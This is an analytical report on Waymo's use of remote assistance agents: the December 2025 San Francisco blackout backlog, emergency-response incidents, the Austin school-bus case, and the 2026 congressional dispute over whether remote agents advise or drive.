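The strength of this finding depends on how demanding the guideline is. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) is a 25-page document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme within SAE. Aurora, a consortium member, told Markey that it had led the consortium's effort to define remote assistance. The guideline distinguishes assistance from driving and outlines a process in which the car collects data, a trigger produces a request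 and a person responds. It gives examples of triggers and of the data an assistant might need, and suggests what training to consider. Darcyne Foldenauer, the consortium's director, told AutoVision News that it tries to keep its guidelines "very open" so that any developer or fleet operator can use them.

An open-ended guideline helps companies agree on terms but is less useful for judging whether a service performs well. The audit independently supports Waymo's claims that its agents usually give advice and that the training it describes takes place. Waymo reports no audit finding on the 2 mph tool, which existed by March 2025 and would have been the hardest case for the auditors to classify.

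In its accounts of the audit, Waymo also doesn't mention auditors measuring how often agents answer correctly, or giving the ADS bad advice to see whether it would refuse. Watching agents work for a few days would reveal little about either, because serious mistakes should be rare and the ADS may settle a question before a wrong answer arrives. Waymo also doesn't report a test of how long cars would wait if hundreds asked for help at once. A power cut in San Francisco tested this on 20 December 2025, about a month after Waymo announced that it had passed the audit.

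## December 2025: the San Francisco blackout and cars that waited for answers

On the afternoon of 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric, the local power company, blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025). Traffic lights failed, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home. Waymo later told the CPUC that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

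Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a Waymo blog post published three days later. But at some signals, a car first sent a confirmation check and waited for an agent's answer.

### The evening backlog

Waymo says this mostly worked for the first few hours. The outage began at about 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The volume of confirmation checks stayed near its usual level until about 5 p.m. Answers then took longer, and some cars waiting at intersections without working signals added to the congestion.

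The late surge has no obvious explanation. At a Board of Supervisors hearing on 2 March 2026, covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain blamed the scale of the blackout and the system's caution at fully dark signals. Darkness and crowds may also have contributed. The sun set just before 5 p.m., and Michele Riva, an engineer, told Mijares Torres that his Waymo had worked on quieter streets but stopped a minute from his destination, at a busy junction where many people were crossing. He tried to reach customer support for about three minutes, then gave up and walked.

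Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Trips already under way continued at first, because Waymo's practice is to get riders to their destinations. The city received most of its reports about stopped cars after the suspension, between 6 and 8 p.m. Cars returning to depots, like those carrying passengers, could still need remote assistance at dark traffic signals. The service resumed the next day, except where the power was still out.

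The CPUC counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo logged 1,593 of these in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported this as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is nearly twice the number of cars in the area, which averaged about two stops each. Waymo also pointed out that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that it cannot always tell from its logs whether a car really needed help.

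The car resumed driving after more than 96 per cent of the stops. According to KQED, Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars in 62 cases, and first responders moved a car in two more.

At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled or to give a timeline, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the total number of stalled cars three weeks later. San Francisco had asked for this kind of count before the CPUC's vote in 2023. The CPUC now collects it, but Waymo claims confidentiality for its quarterly reports, so the city still cannot see where the stops happened or how long each one lasted.

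### An ambulance and two fires

The city's evidence is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which SFMTA also filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments. The table combines the filing's timings with the time Waymo gave for the suspension and the time of a text message reported in Mass Transit's *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

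| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo blocking traffic, which firefighters have to move |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send an ambulance towards Natoma and 7th streets; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo's hotline for first responders and ask it to move the car |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to a second fire, near Grant Avenue, and tell robotaxi companies to avoid the area |
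| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls the hotline about a Waymo blocking Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive about a car keeping a fire engine from the Grant Avenue fire |
| 5:53 p.m. | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service; city staff call again to ask when a Waymo crew will reach the ambulance |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report what happened to the patient. On Grant Avenue, the first fire unit had arrived within four minutes, so the Waymo delayed only a later unit. Stopped Waymos also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay.

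Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day, the large majority of them unrelated to robotaxis.

SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving automated cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It admits it cannot cleanly separate the harm caused by the cars from that caused by the blackout, and it believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. The 40-minute delay is better evidence than the totals because the city tied it to a particular car and recorded the calls as they happened.

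The city's records also cast some doubt on Waymo's statement that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. Firefighters had to move a car at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. These cars may have stopped for some other reason, but the problems for emergency services started well before the surge in confirmation checks.

At the hearing, Waymo blamed the surge for slow responses to both hotline calls and its cars' requests. Its Event Response Team deals with the police and is made up of remote assistance agents, so the two kinds of request may have competed for some of the same people. However, the hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when there was no citywide blackout. Dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

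### How the queue could have formed

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent that evening or how long they waited for answers. The following example, in which every figure except the number of agents is invented, shows how a queue could form so quickly. Suppose 70 agents, about the number Waymo says it has on duty at any time, each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they clear 140 a minute. Suppose also that 1,000 cars are on the road, and that each needs an answer after every *D* minutes of driving and stands still until it gets one.

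If the average wait is *W* minutes, each car sends a request every *D* + *W* minutes, and the fleet sends 1,000/(*D* + *W*) requests a minute. When the agents are fully occupied, that rate settles at the 140 requests a minute they can answer, so *W* = 1,000/140 − *D*. If *D* is three minutes, the average wait is about 4.1 minutes instead of half a minute. Both waits include the time the agent spends on the answer.

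| Driving time between requests | Average wait | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | about 0.5 minutes | 16 |
| 10 minutes | about 0.5 minutes | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 3 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 580 |

No lasting queue forms if each car requests help every 30 minutes, or even every ten. A queue starts when the driving time between requests falls below about 6.6 minutes, and it lasts until the cars request help less often, some leave the road, or more agents log in. Slower answers make the waits much longer. If each answer took a minute, cars requesting help every three minutes would wait more than 11 minutes.

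On an ordinary day, cars request help for mostly unrelated reasons, such as cones in Phoenix or a lorry blocking the way in Atlanta. If each car sends a request every 30 minutes, the fleet sends about 33 a minute, and chance alone would rarely push that above 50. Seventy agents could then handle more than four times the average demand. But a blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at the same time, and staffing based on average demand cannot cope with that, even with a generous margin.

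Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Smith also suspected that companies sort and assign requests poorly when there are too many, which could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. He was speculating, but Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had since introduced a form of triage for operational problems.

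Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on agents in the Philippines during a local emergency. Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage. He was probably right, because distance adds little to the delay. The number of agents matters much more. Jain said Waymo forecasts demand for remote assistance and can increase the supply to match, but on 20 December the supply evidently did not grow fast enough. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not tell the supervisors how many staff the company had added for future surges.

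### Requests that resolve themselves

Two months after the blackout, Waymo told Senator Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. This can be true even though cars waited at junctions, if the statement covers all requests over a long period and the backlog came from the minority that require an answer. If the cars in the example sent nine other requests for each one they had to wait on, and resolved all nine before an agent opened them, 90 per cent of requests would need no answer, but the queue for the rest would be just as long.

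Slow answers also give a car more time to solve its problem alone. If traffic clears after two minutes, a request with a three-minute wait counts as resolved by the ADS, though a faster agent would have answered it first. The share of requests that the ADS resolves could rise during a backlog, so it is a poor measure of how well the cars manage without people. The share of requests that leave a car stopped until someone replies would be more useful, but Waymo does not publish it.

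In 96 per cent of the stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Waymo describes those cars as "driving fully autonomously" when they left, which would be true whether the ADS had worked out the problem or an agent had just told it to go. The figure therefore also does not show how many cars depended on a person to get moving.

### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo's main remedy was to make its cars request confirmation less often. The company said in its blog post that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It was now revising them to suit a much larger fleet.

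Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which tells the cars there that a dark signal is part of a general power cut. It told the CPUC in January that this would reduce the number of requests. By March, Jain went further, saying that cars that know about a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that its staff can respond before a long queue forms.

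This is a sensible way to deal with correlated requests. In the invented example, increasing the driving time between requests from three minutes to ten removes the queue without adding agents. Removing it at the three-minute interval would take about 143 agents, roughly twice as many.

But the change also removes a human check when junctions are unusually chaotic. If agents almost always told the cars to go, the check was doing little good and Waymo was right to drop it, but if they often told cars to wait, dropping it could cause some dangerous crossings. Waymo has not published how often agents told cars to wait. It also does not say how many of the 7,000 successful crossings followed a confirmation check, so that figure does not show whether the check was useful.

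The change also applies only to dark signals, and other events can cause trouble across a fleet at once. Philip Koopman told Reuters that regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Mary Cummings, now at George Mason University, wanted federal rules to guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. An earthquake could also damage the mobile network, and then extra agents would not help.

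Smaller events have already stranded several cars at once. Over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so an event like this creates a queue for roadside crews rather than for remote assistants. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The same month, Waymo recalled its cars partly over how they handled junctions where a person was directing traffic, according to Hogan. Police had directed traffic at junctions during the blackout, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may ignore the officer.

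Waymo also said it would update the training it had given to more than 25,000 first responders. It told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and its training for hotline staff. It apologised for its poor communication on the night, but would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. The city also wanted its "avoid the area" messages to feed directly into Waymo's software, but Cooper would not commit to that at the hearing.

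From 1 July 2026, California law requires companies running driverless cars to let first responders reach a human operator by phone within 30 seconds. Mahmood called the gap between that limit and the 50-minute hold "massive". The limit applies to calls from emergency workers but not to requests from cars, so Waymo could meet it while its cars still waited for minutes at a junction.

### Police officers and firefighters at the wheel

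San Francisco firefighters usually start by directing a stopped robotaxi with hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If remote staff cannot reposition the car, the company can release it for a firefighter to drive. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy fire chief, told the hearing that firefighters cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they do, remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

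Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders moved its cars during the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases. SFMTA counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved automated cars, and thought the real number was probably higher. The city's count may be more complete, since a crew in a hurry has little reason to report back to Waymo afterwards.

Even four cases are few for a fleet of 829 cars, but each took emergency workers away from their duties. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the Department of Emergency Management, said first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied too much on first responders. Smith argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the robotaxi companies.

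The Austin shooting happened on 1 March 2026, the day before the hearing. It killed four people in the city centre, including the gunman, and injured 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. According to The Austin Chronicle, Commander Roger Patterson of the local ambulance service told a city committee that about eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance. A police officer then had to drive it away.

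There was no citywide surge of requests in Austin, so a larger remote staff might not have helped. The car got stuck partway through a U-turn at the edge of an emergency scene. Koopman told Axios that people are remarkably good at muddling through new and uncertain situations, which is where machine learning is at its worst. A remote assistant could in principle have proposed a way out, but it is unclear whether the car had sent a request for help before the officer arrived.

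Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the blocked ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure". He argued that a system that cannot handle flashing lights and sirens in a crisis should come off the road until its developer proves it can. The local ambulance service was calmer and said its crews are trained to deal with unresponsive driverless cars. Taking every Waymo off the road would also give up the reduction in injury crashes, which is a lot to lose over a delay of under three minutes. But Lohr is right that training the crews doesn't fix the car, and the same delay could be fatal on a street with no other way through.

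Austin could do little except train its staff, because Texas has banned cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). San Francisco is similarly limited because California's state agencies hold most of the power to regulate Waymo. Police officers and firefighters from both cities move the cars, but neither city can set limits on the fleets.

Body camera footage released in June 2026 showed a Dallas County deputy constable driving an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion at a block of flats (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*). That month, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reported that new state rules would require robotaxi companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan. In July, the federal road safety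 regulator said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the companies (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

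## The 2026 dispute over whether remote assistants only advise

The argument over Waymo's remote staff reached Congress on 4 February 2026, when a US Senate committee held a hearing on self-driving cars. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, wanted a national safety standard to replace varying state laws, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026). Senator Markey was more interested in the remote staff, and had written to Waymo and six other companies about them the day before.

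Under Markey's questioning, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that some of the remote assistants work in the Philippines. He added, "They do not remotely drive the vehicles." A reporter who watched the whole hearing quoted him in techyes' *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not 'controlling' Waymo robotaxis* (2026). Peña called the assistants' guidance an input and said the Waymo vehicle was "always in charge of the dynamic driving tasks". Markey called the use of overseas staff "completely unacceptable", according to Miller's *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026).

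Some of the coverage described remote guidance as remote driving. NDTV reported that the robotaxis could "switch to remote drivers" in unusual situations. Futurism replaced an alarming headline after three or four hours, according to The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. The new headline was *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention* (2026), but the article's web address still contains "controlled". Waymo had already told California about remote help in 2018 and published a detailed post about it in 2024, so the new information from Peña was where some of the staff worked.

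Waymo made its full claim two weeks later, in its letter to Markey. It said that agents advise only when the ADS sends a request, that the ADS performs the dynamic driving task throughout, and that the ADS can reject the advice. Waymo worded the last point in several ways, writing in one passage that the ADS can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate" and in another that the ADS is designed to refuse "path suggestions that are unsafe, based on real-time conditions".

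Many requests do not involve a path, however. Waymo told The Autopian that they are often multiple-choice questions. Before the hearing, an agent had answered one wrongly in Austin, but the public did not learn of it for another month.

### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the case on 3 March 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its driver's side had two stop arms, or hinged signs, extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped.

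An empty Waymo traveling in the opposite direction from the school bus was the first vehicle to stop. (The International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) later placed it behind the bus.) Three cars then passed the bus, going in the same direction as the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by on its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

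The NTSB has not explained why the agent got it wrong. The other cars may have misled the agent, because someone who sees four drivers pass a bus might assume that its signals are off. Waymo's tools let agents rewind the video, which could have shown whether the signals were on, but the NTSB does not say whether this agent did so or how long the agent took to answer.

The exchange followed the procedure Waymo describes. The car sent a factual question and a remote agent answered it. The agent had no control of the wheel and never proposed a manoeuvre, and the ADS did all the steering and accelerating. Under SAE International's definitions this is clearly remote assistance, much closer to the example of the empty bag in the road than to drawing a path.

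Yet the agent's answer appears to have determined what the car did. The Waymo had stopped correctly and moved off only after the "No". If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have stayed until the bus finished loading. An agent can therefore strongly influence a driving decision without controlling the car's movements, and Waymo's assurances are mostly about control.

### Why the ADS accepted the answer

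The cyclist in Waymo's 2024 video was a physical hazard that the car could detect for itself. But the law requires drivers to wait for a stopped school bus even when the road ahead is empty, because a child might run out from behind the bus a moment later. An ADS that checks only whether it is about to hit something will not detect a reason to wait.

To reject the agent's answer, the ADS would have had to disagree about what the lights and arms meant, and that was exactly what it had asked. Some arithmetic with invented figures shows how little room this leaves. Suppose the ADS thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions wrongly once in 100 times. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active becomes

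(0.60 × 0.01) ÷ (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

An ADS that treats its remote assistants as reasonably reliable will accept their answer. A "No" would leave it evenly divided only if it had already put the probability of a "Yes" about the signals at 99 per cent, and then it would have had little reason to ask. The right to reject advice therefore matters least on the questions where the car most needs help.

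But a 1.5 per cent chance is still one in 67, and passing a loading bus could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily only holds up traffic for a short time. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car drives past something that might be an active school bus. If the two agents' errors were independent, a second "No" would cut the risk in this example to about one in 6,500. The actual reduction would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture tend to make the same mistake. Alternatively, the car could stay stopped while its own cameras detect anything resembling an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says.

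### The recall and what it did not fix

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses illegally for months, at first for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, explains the original cause. The cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, a new software release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way.

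The remedy was new software that stopped the ADS from prioritizing this courtesy over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault. It had installed the software in every affected car before announcing the recall, so the recall took no cars off the road.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a Waymo slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
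| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5 to 17 November 2025 | Waymo installs the software fix |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | The agent in Michigan answers "No" |
| 14 January 2026 | A Waymo passes an Austin bus on a special-needs route |
| 25 March 2026 | Another Waymo passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry, into whether the fix worked |

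The 12 January case is consistent with the software repair having worked and a remote agent having made the mistake, because the Waymo stopped for the bus and stayed there until it received the wrong answer. So far, this is the only case in which investigators have publicly described an agent's mistake, so it does not show that agents caused the other violations after the repair. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the software. NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of these later incidents. If agents gave wrong answers in many of them, another change to the driving software might not be enough.

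Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone detecting the violation. Most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, as Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, while those from Atlanta depend on chance witnesses.

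The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, according to Topka's NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025). Waymo declined, as Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

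Peña said Waymo was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman thinks the cars' record of passing stopped buses is perhaps ten times worse, which he calls a back-of-the-envelope estimate. These claims are about different things, since a car could break the rule more often and still be better at avoiding a child. Waymo's executives looked at how often human drivers break the rule before deciding on the recall, but the recall report omits those rates. On East Oltorf Street, at least, human drivers had a poor record of stopping for school buses.

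The NTSB may eventually explain the agent's error. Its account was still preliminary in September 2026 and did not name a probable cause, although an article in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), suggested that the agency had already explained the error. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the agency has since widened the inquiry to include the 25 March case. Koopman expects a final report 12 to 24 months after the inquiry opened in January 2026, so in 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and Koopman notes that NHTSA has failed to respond satisfactorily to several earlier ones on automated driving.

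### The Santa Monica collision

Eleven days after the Austin case, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and crossed the road quickly from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo, which was empty and travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation five days later.

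In the NTSB's account, remote staff played no part in the collision. It probably happened too fast for anyone outside the car to help. Afterwards, with the Waymo stopped in its lane, an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later "provided the vehicle with directions to move to the curb", where it waited for the police.

This was a normal and useful form of remote assistance. SAE International allows an assistant to give an ADS a new goal, which can be a place at the kerb. But the event doesn't quite match what Waymo says in its letter, that a car that detects a collision will pull over whether or not a person confirms it. This car stopped in the road and moved to the kerb only after an agent gave it directions. The NTSB does not say whether it could have done so without help.

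Staying still was probably the right choice. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had knocked her into its path. Bryant Walker Smith recounts the case in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (2026), which he wrote for senators after testifying at the February hearing. Pulling over automatically is dangerous if someone is lying under the car, so it is a valuable safeguard to have a remote agent look at the scene before the car moves. This also gives the agent real influence, because the car may have no better information if the agent overlooks the person on the ground.

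A report from San Francisco describes a more direct failure, in which remote guidance sent a Waymo through a red light in early 2024. This report is less reliable than the account of the Austin case. Koopman mentions a reported Waymo mishap in which an assistant supplied the colour of a traffic light. This may be the same event, but he gives no date or place. If the San Francisco incident happened as described, it involved the same kind of error as the Austin case, because the car's sensors could have detected a clear road while the light was red.

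### What it means to be in charge

Koopman objected to Peña's testimony the day after the hearing, before anyone outside the investigation knew about the "No" from Novi. Peña had said that the vehicle was always in charge of the driving task. Koopman argued that this did not deny that a human does some of the task, since a person can be in charge of a job while someone else does part of it.

Koopman also objected to the description of guidance as "just one additional input". In a modern car, the accelerator pedal is also only an input. A computer combines it with others to calculate how much power to send to the wheels, but the person pressing the pedal is still driving. Koopman argued that calling something an input therefore does not establish whether the person who supplies it is a driver.

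Koopman asked to see a written statement from Waymo that its remote assistants are not drivers. Twelve days later, Waymo came close to providing one in its letter to Markey. It wrote, "We do not utilize remote drivers," and said that its agents do not "directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Its answer to Markey's specific question about remote driving is a little narrower. There, Waymo denies using remote driving "where a human performs the Dynamic Driving Task". SAE International's definition of remote driving also covers a person who performs only part of the task, which is the case Koopman is asking about. Waymo cites that definition in a footnote, so it may have meant to deny that case too.

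The main obstacle to Koopman's argument is the SAE standard, which treats the ADS as performing the whole driving task even when an assistant has to identify an empty bag for it. Recognising the signals on a school bus is the same kind of help, so the agent in Novi was not driving under the standard. However, the standard assigns the entire task to the ADS whatever help it receives, and so does not distinguish trivial help from decisive help. Koopman's criticism is stronger against the definition than against Waymo's use of it.

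Koopman's own classification has problems too. He suggests that a Waymo arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help, then returns to Level 4. Level 2 requires constant human supervision, as in Google's commuter trial. The agent in Novi answered one question and could not brake the car, so the label would wrongly suggest that somebody was supervising it. Koopman does not insist on the label, and he thinks what matters is whether the car and its assistants are safe enough in combination.

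### "Phoning a friend"

Miller, who writes a newsletter about transport, considers remote assistance normal and desirable. Miller compares it to taxi drivers radioing their dispatchers when they are unsure, which nobody takes as a sign that they cannot drive. Miller argues that no company can foresee every situation on the road, so a car that never requested help would either stop or drive on when it should not. Miller also argues that waiting for a system that needs no help would mean more deaths, because human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States.

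This is a convincing defence of requesting help, and the Austin case does not undermine it. It would have been worse if the Waymo had misread the bus and driven past without requesting help. But Miller also expects the ADS to check each answer against its own sensor data, and to reject the answer or ask again if the two conflict. The Waymo in Austin did neither, as far as the NTSB's account shows. The taxi comparison obscures how hard this check can be. A taxi driver who radios a dispatcher can still see the street and ignore a bad reply, but the Waymo requested help because it could not interpret what was in front of it.

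The Autopian also called the reaction to the hearing alarmist. It argued that no human was driving the Waymos, because a person would not have made so many misguided decisions around a vehicle as obvious as a school bus. That inference was reasonable in early February, when the known cases came from the software fault, but three weeks earlier a remote assistant had made such a mistake, telling a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

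Smith avoids the argument over who is driving by treating the company as the driver. In his view, Waymo operates its cars through machines and people, and is answerable for both. Engineers would still need to know whether the software or the agent made the mistake on East Oltorf Street in order to fix it, but a parent or police officer looking for someone to hold responsible would not. Companies would also have one less reason to understate the importance of their remote staff.

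The distinction between advice and driving is still useful under Smith's approach. A remote driver can crash a car by reacting too late, so a regulator would want strict limits on delay. A remote assistant mainly causes harm by giving a wrong answer, so a regulator would want to know how often assistants are wrong and how the cars respond when they are.

### Licences and offices in the Philippines

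Markey published the results of his investigation at the end of March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his Senate office based on letters and follow-up answers from the seven companies. Waymo was the only one with remote staff abroad. It was also the only one where a large share of the staff had no US driving licence, because its agents in the Philippines need only a licence valid there. (Motional had made an exception for a few people who could not get a licence because of a physical disability.)

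Markey's office argues that a US licence shows that a person has learned American road rules, and that a foreign licence cannot replace it. Waymo answered that its overseas agents never drive the cars and learn the local rules anyway. Training could serve the same purpose as a licence test, and might serve it better, since a licence from one state doesn't prove that someone knows the rules of another. But the concern has some basis. A British reader of The Autopian, who had studied the rules of every state he drove in, commented that the rule about stopping for school buses was the one that would have caught him out.

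The Austin case is poor evidence for Markey's side, although his report relies on it. The report says the incident raises serious questions about whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The NTSB page it cites had already placed the agent in Michigan. Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence, and Markey's office found that the agents without US licences were overseas, so this agent very probably had a US licence. The agent also did not need to know Texas law, only to look at the bus and say whether its signals were on.

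A slow connection is an equally unlikely explanation. The bus had its signals on when the Waymo stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown an active school bus. Markey's office also asks why the Waymo followed unsafe guidance. That is a much better question, and it would be just as important if every agent worked in Michigan.

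The report found that the companies' reported delays varied widely and that no federal standard limited them. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but says no one has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. Markey's office is right that Waymo's delay is longer from the Philippines than from the United States, but the difference is only a tenth of a second.

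Security is a stronger objection to the foreign offices. Markey warned that hostile actors could physically take over a remote centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to Futurism. If Waymo's description of its tools is accurate, intruders could not steer the cars. But they could send false answers to every request for help, and the Austin case suggests that some cars would act on them. They could also ignore requests and strand cars across several cities.

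The Autopian replies that hackers can attack a connection wherever the office is, even in Kansas. That is true of network attacks, but local policing and law affect how easily someone could enter the building or pressure the staff. Waymo says it controls entry to its centres, bans personal electronic devices from the operations floor and encrypts its links with the cars. The Event Response Team works only in the United States, which limits what an intruder abroad could do.

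The foreign offices also raise a question about jobs. The Autopian assumes Waymo chose the Philippines because labour is cheaper there, and notes that until now nobody could move local taxi work overseas. Waymo says the agents are a small part of its workforce and that its operations bring hundreds of jobs to each city it serves. Miller, who defends remote assistance in principle, thinks staffing it across borders makes accountability and oversight harder. He also faults the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its use of remote staff.

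### Mistakes that nobody has to report

Markey's office complained mainly about secrecy. All seven companies refused to say how often their cars receive help. Markey had also asked for details of every crash, disengagement or near miss involving remote assistance. Waymo replied on 17 February that this was confidential business information, and that releasing it would help competitors and endanger national security. Two weeks later, the NTSB published the exchange between the car and the agent in Austin.

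Waymo publishes a good deal about its crashes and says it does not ask NHTSA to hide the written descriptions in its collision reports. Zoox told Markey that its own collision reports would state whether remote staff had played any role. But the incident with the bus in Austin was not a collision, so crash reports would not have covered it. The stop-arm cameras recorded the Waymo driving past but could not have shown that a person in Michigan had told it there were no active signals. Without a federal investigation, the incident would have looked like another software failure.

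Smith argues that credible safety data must include a company's failures as well as its successes, and that outsiders must be able to verify the data. For remote assistance, the most useful figures would be how often agents answer wrongly and how often the ADS rejects a wrong answer. Waymo logs every exchange and measures its agents' accuracy, so it should be able to calculate the first. A company could publish both as percentages without revealing how its software works.

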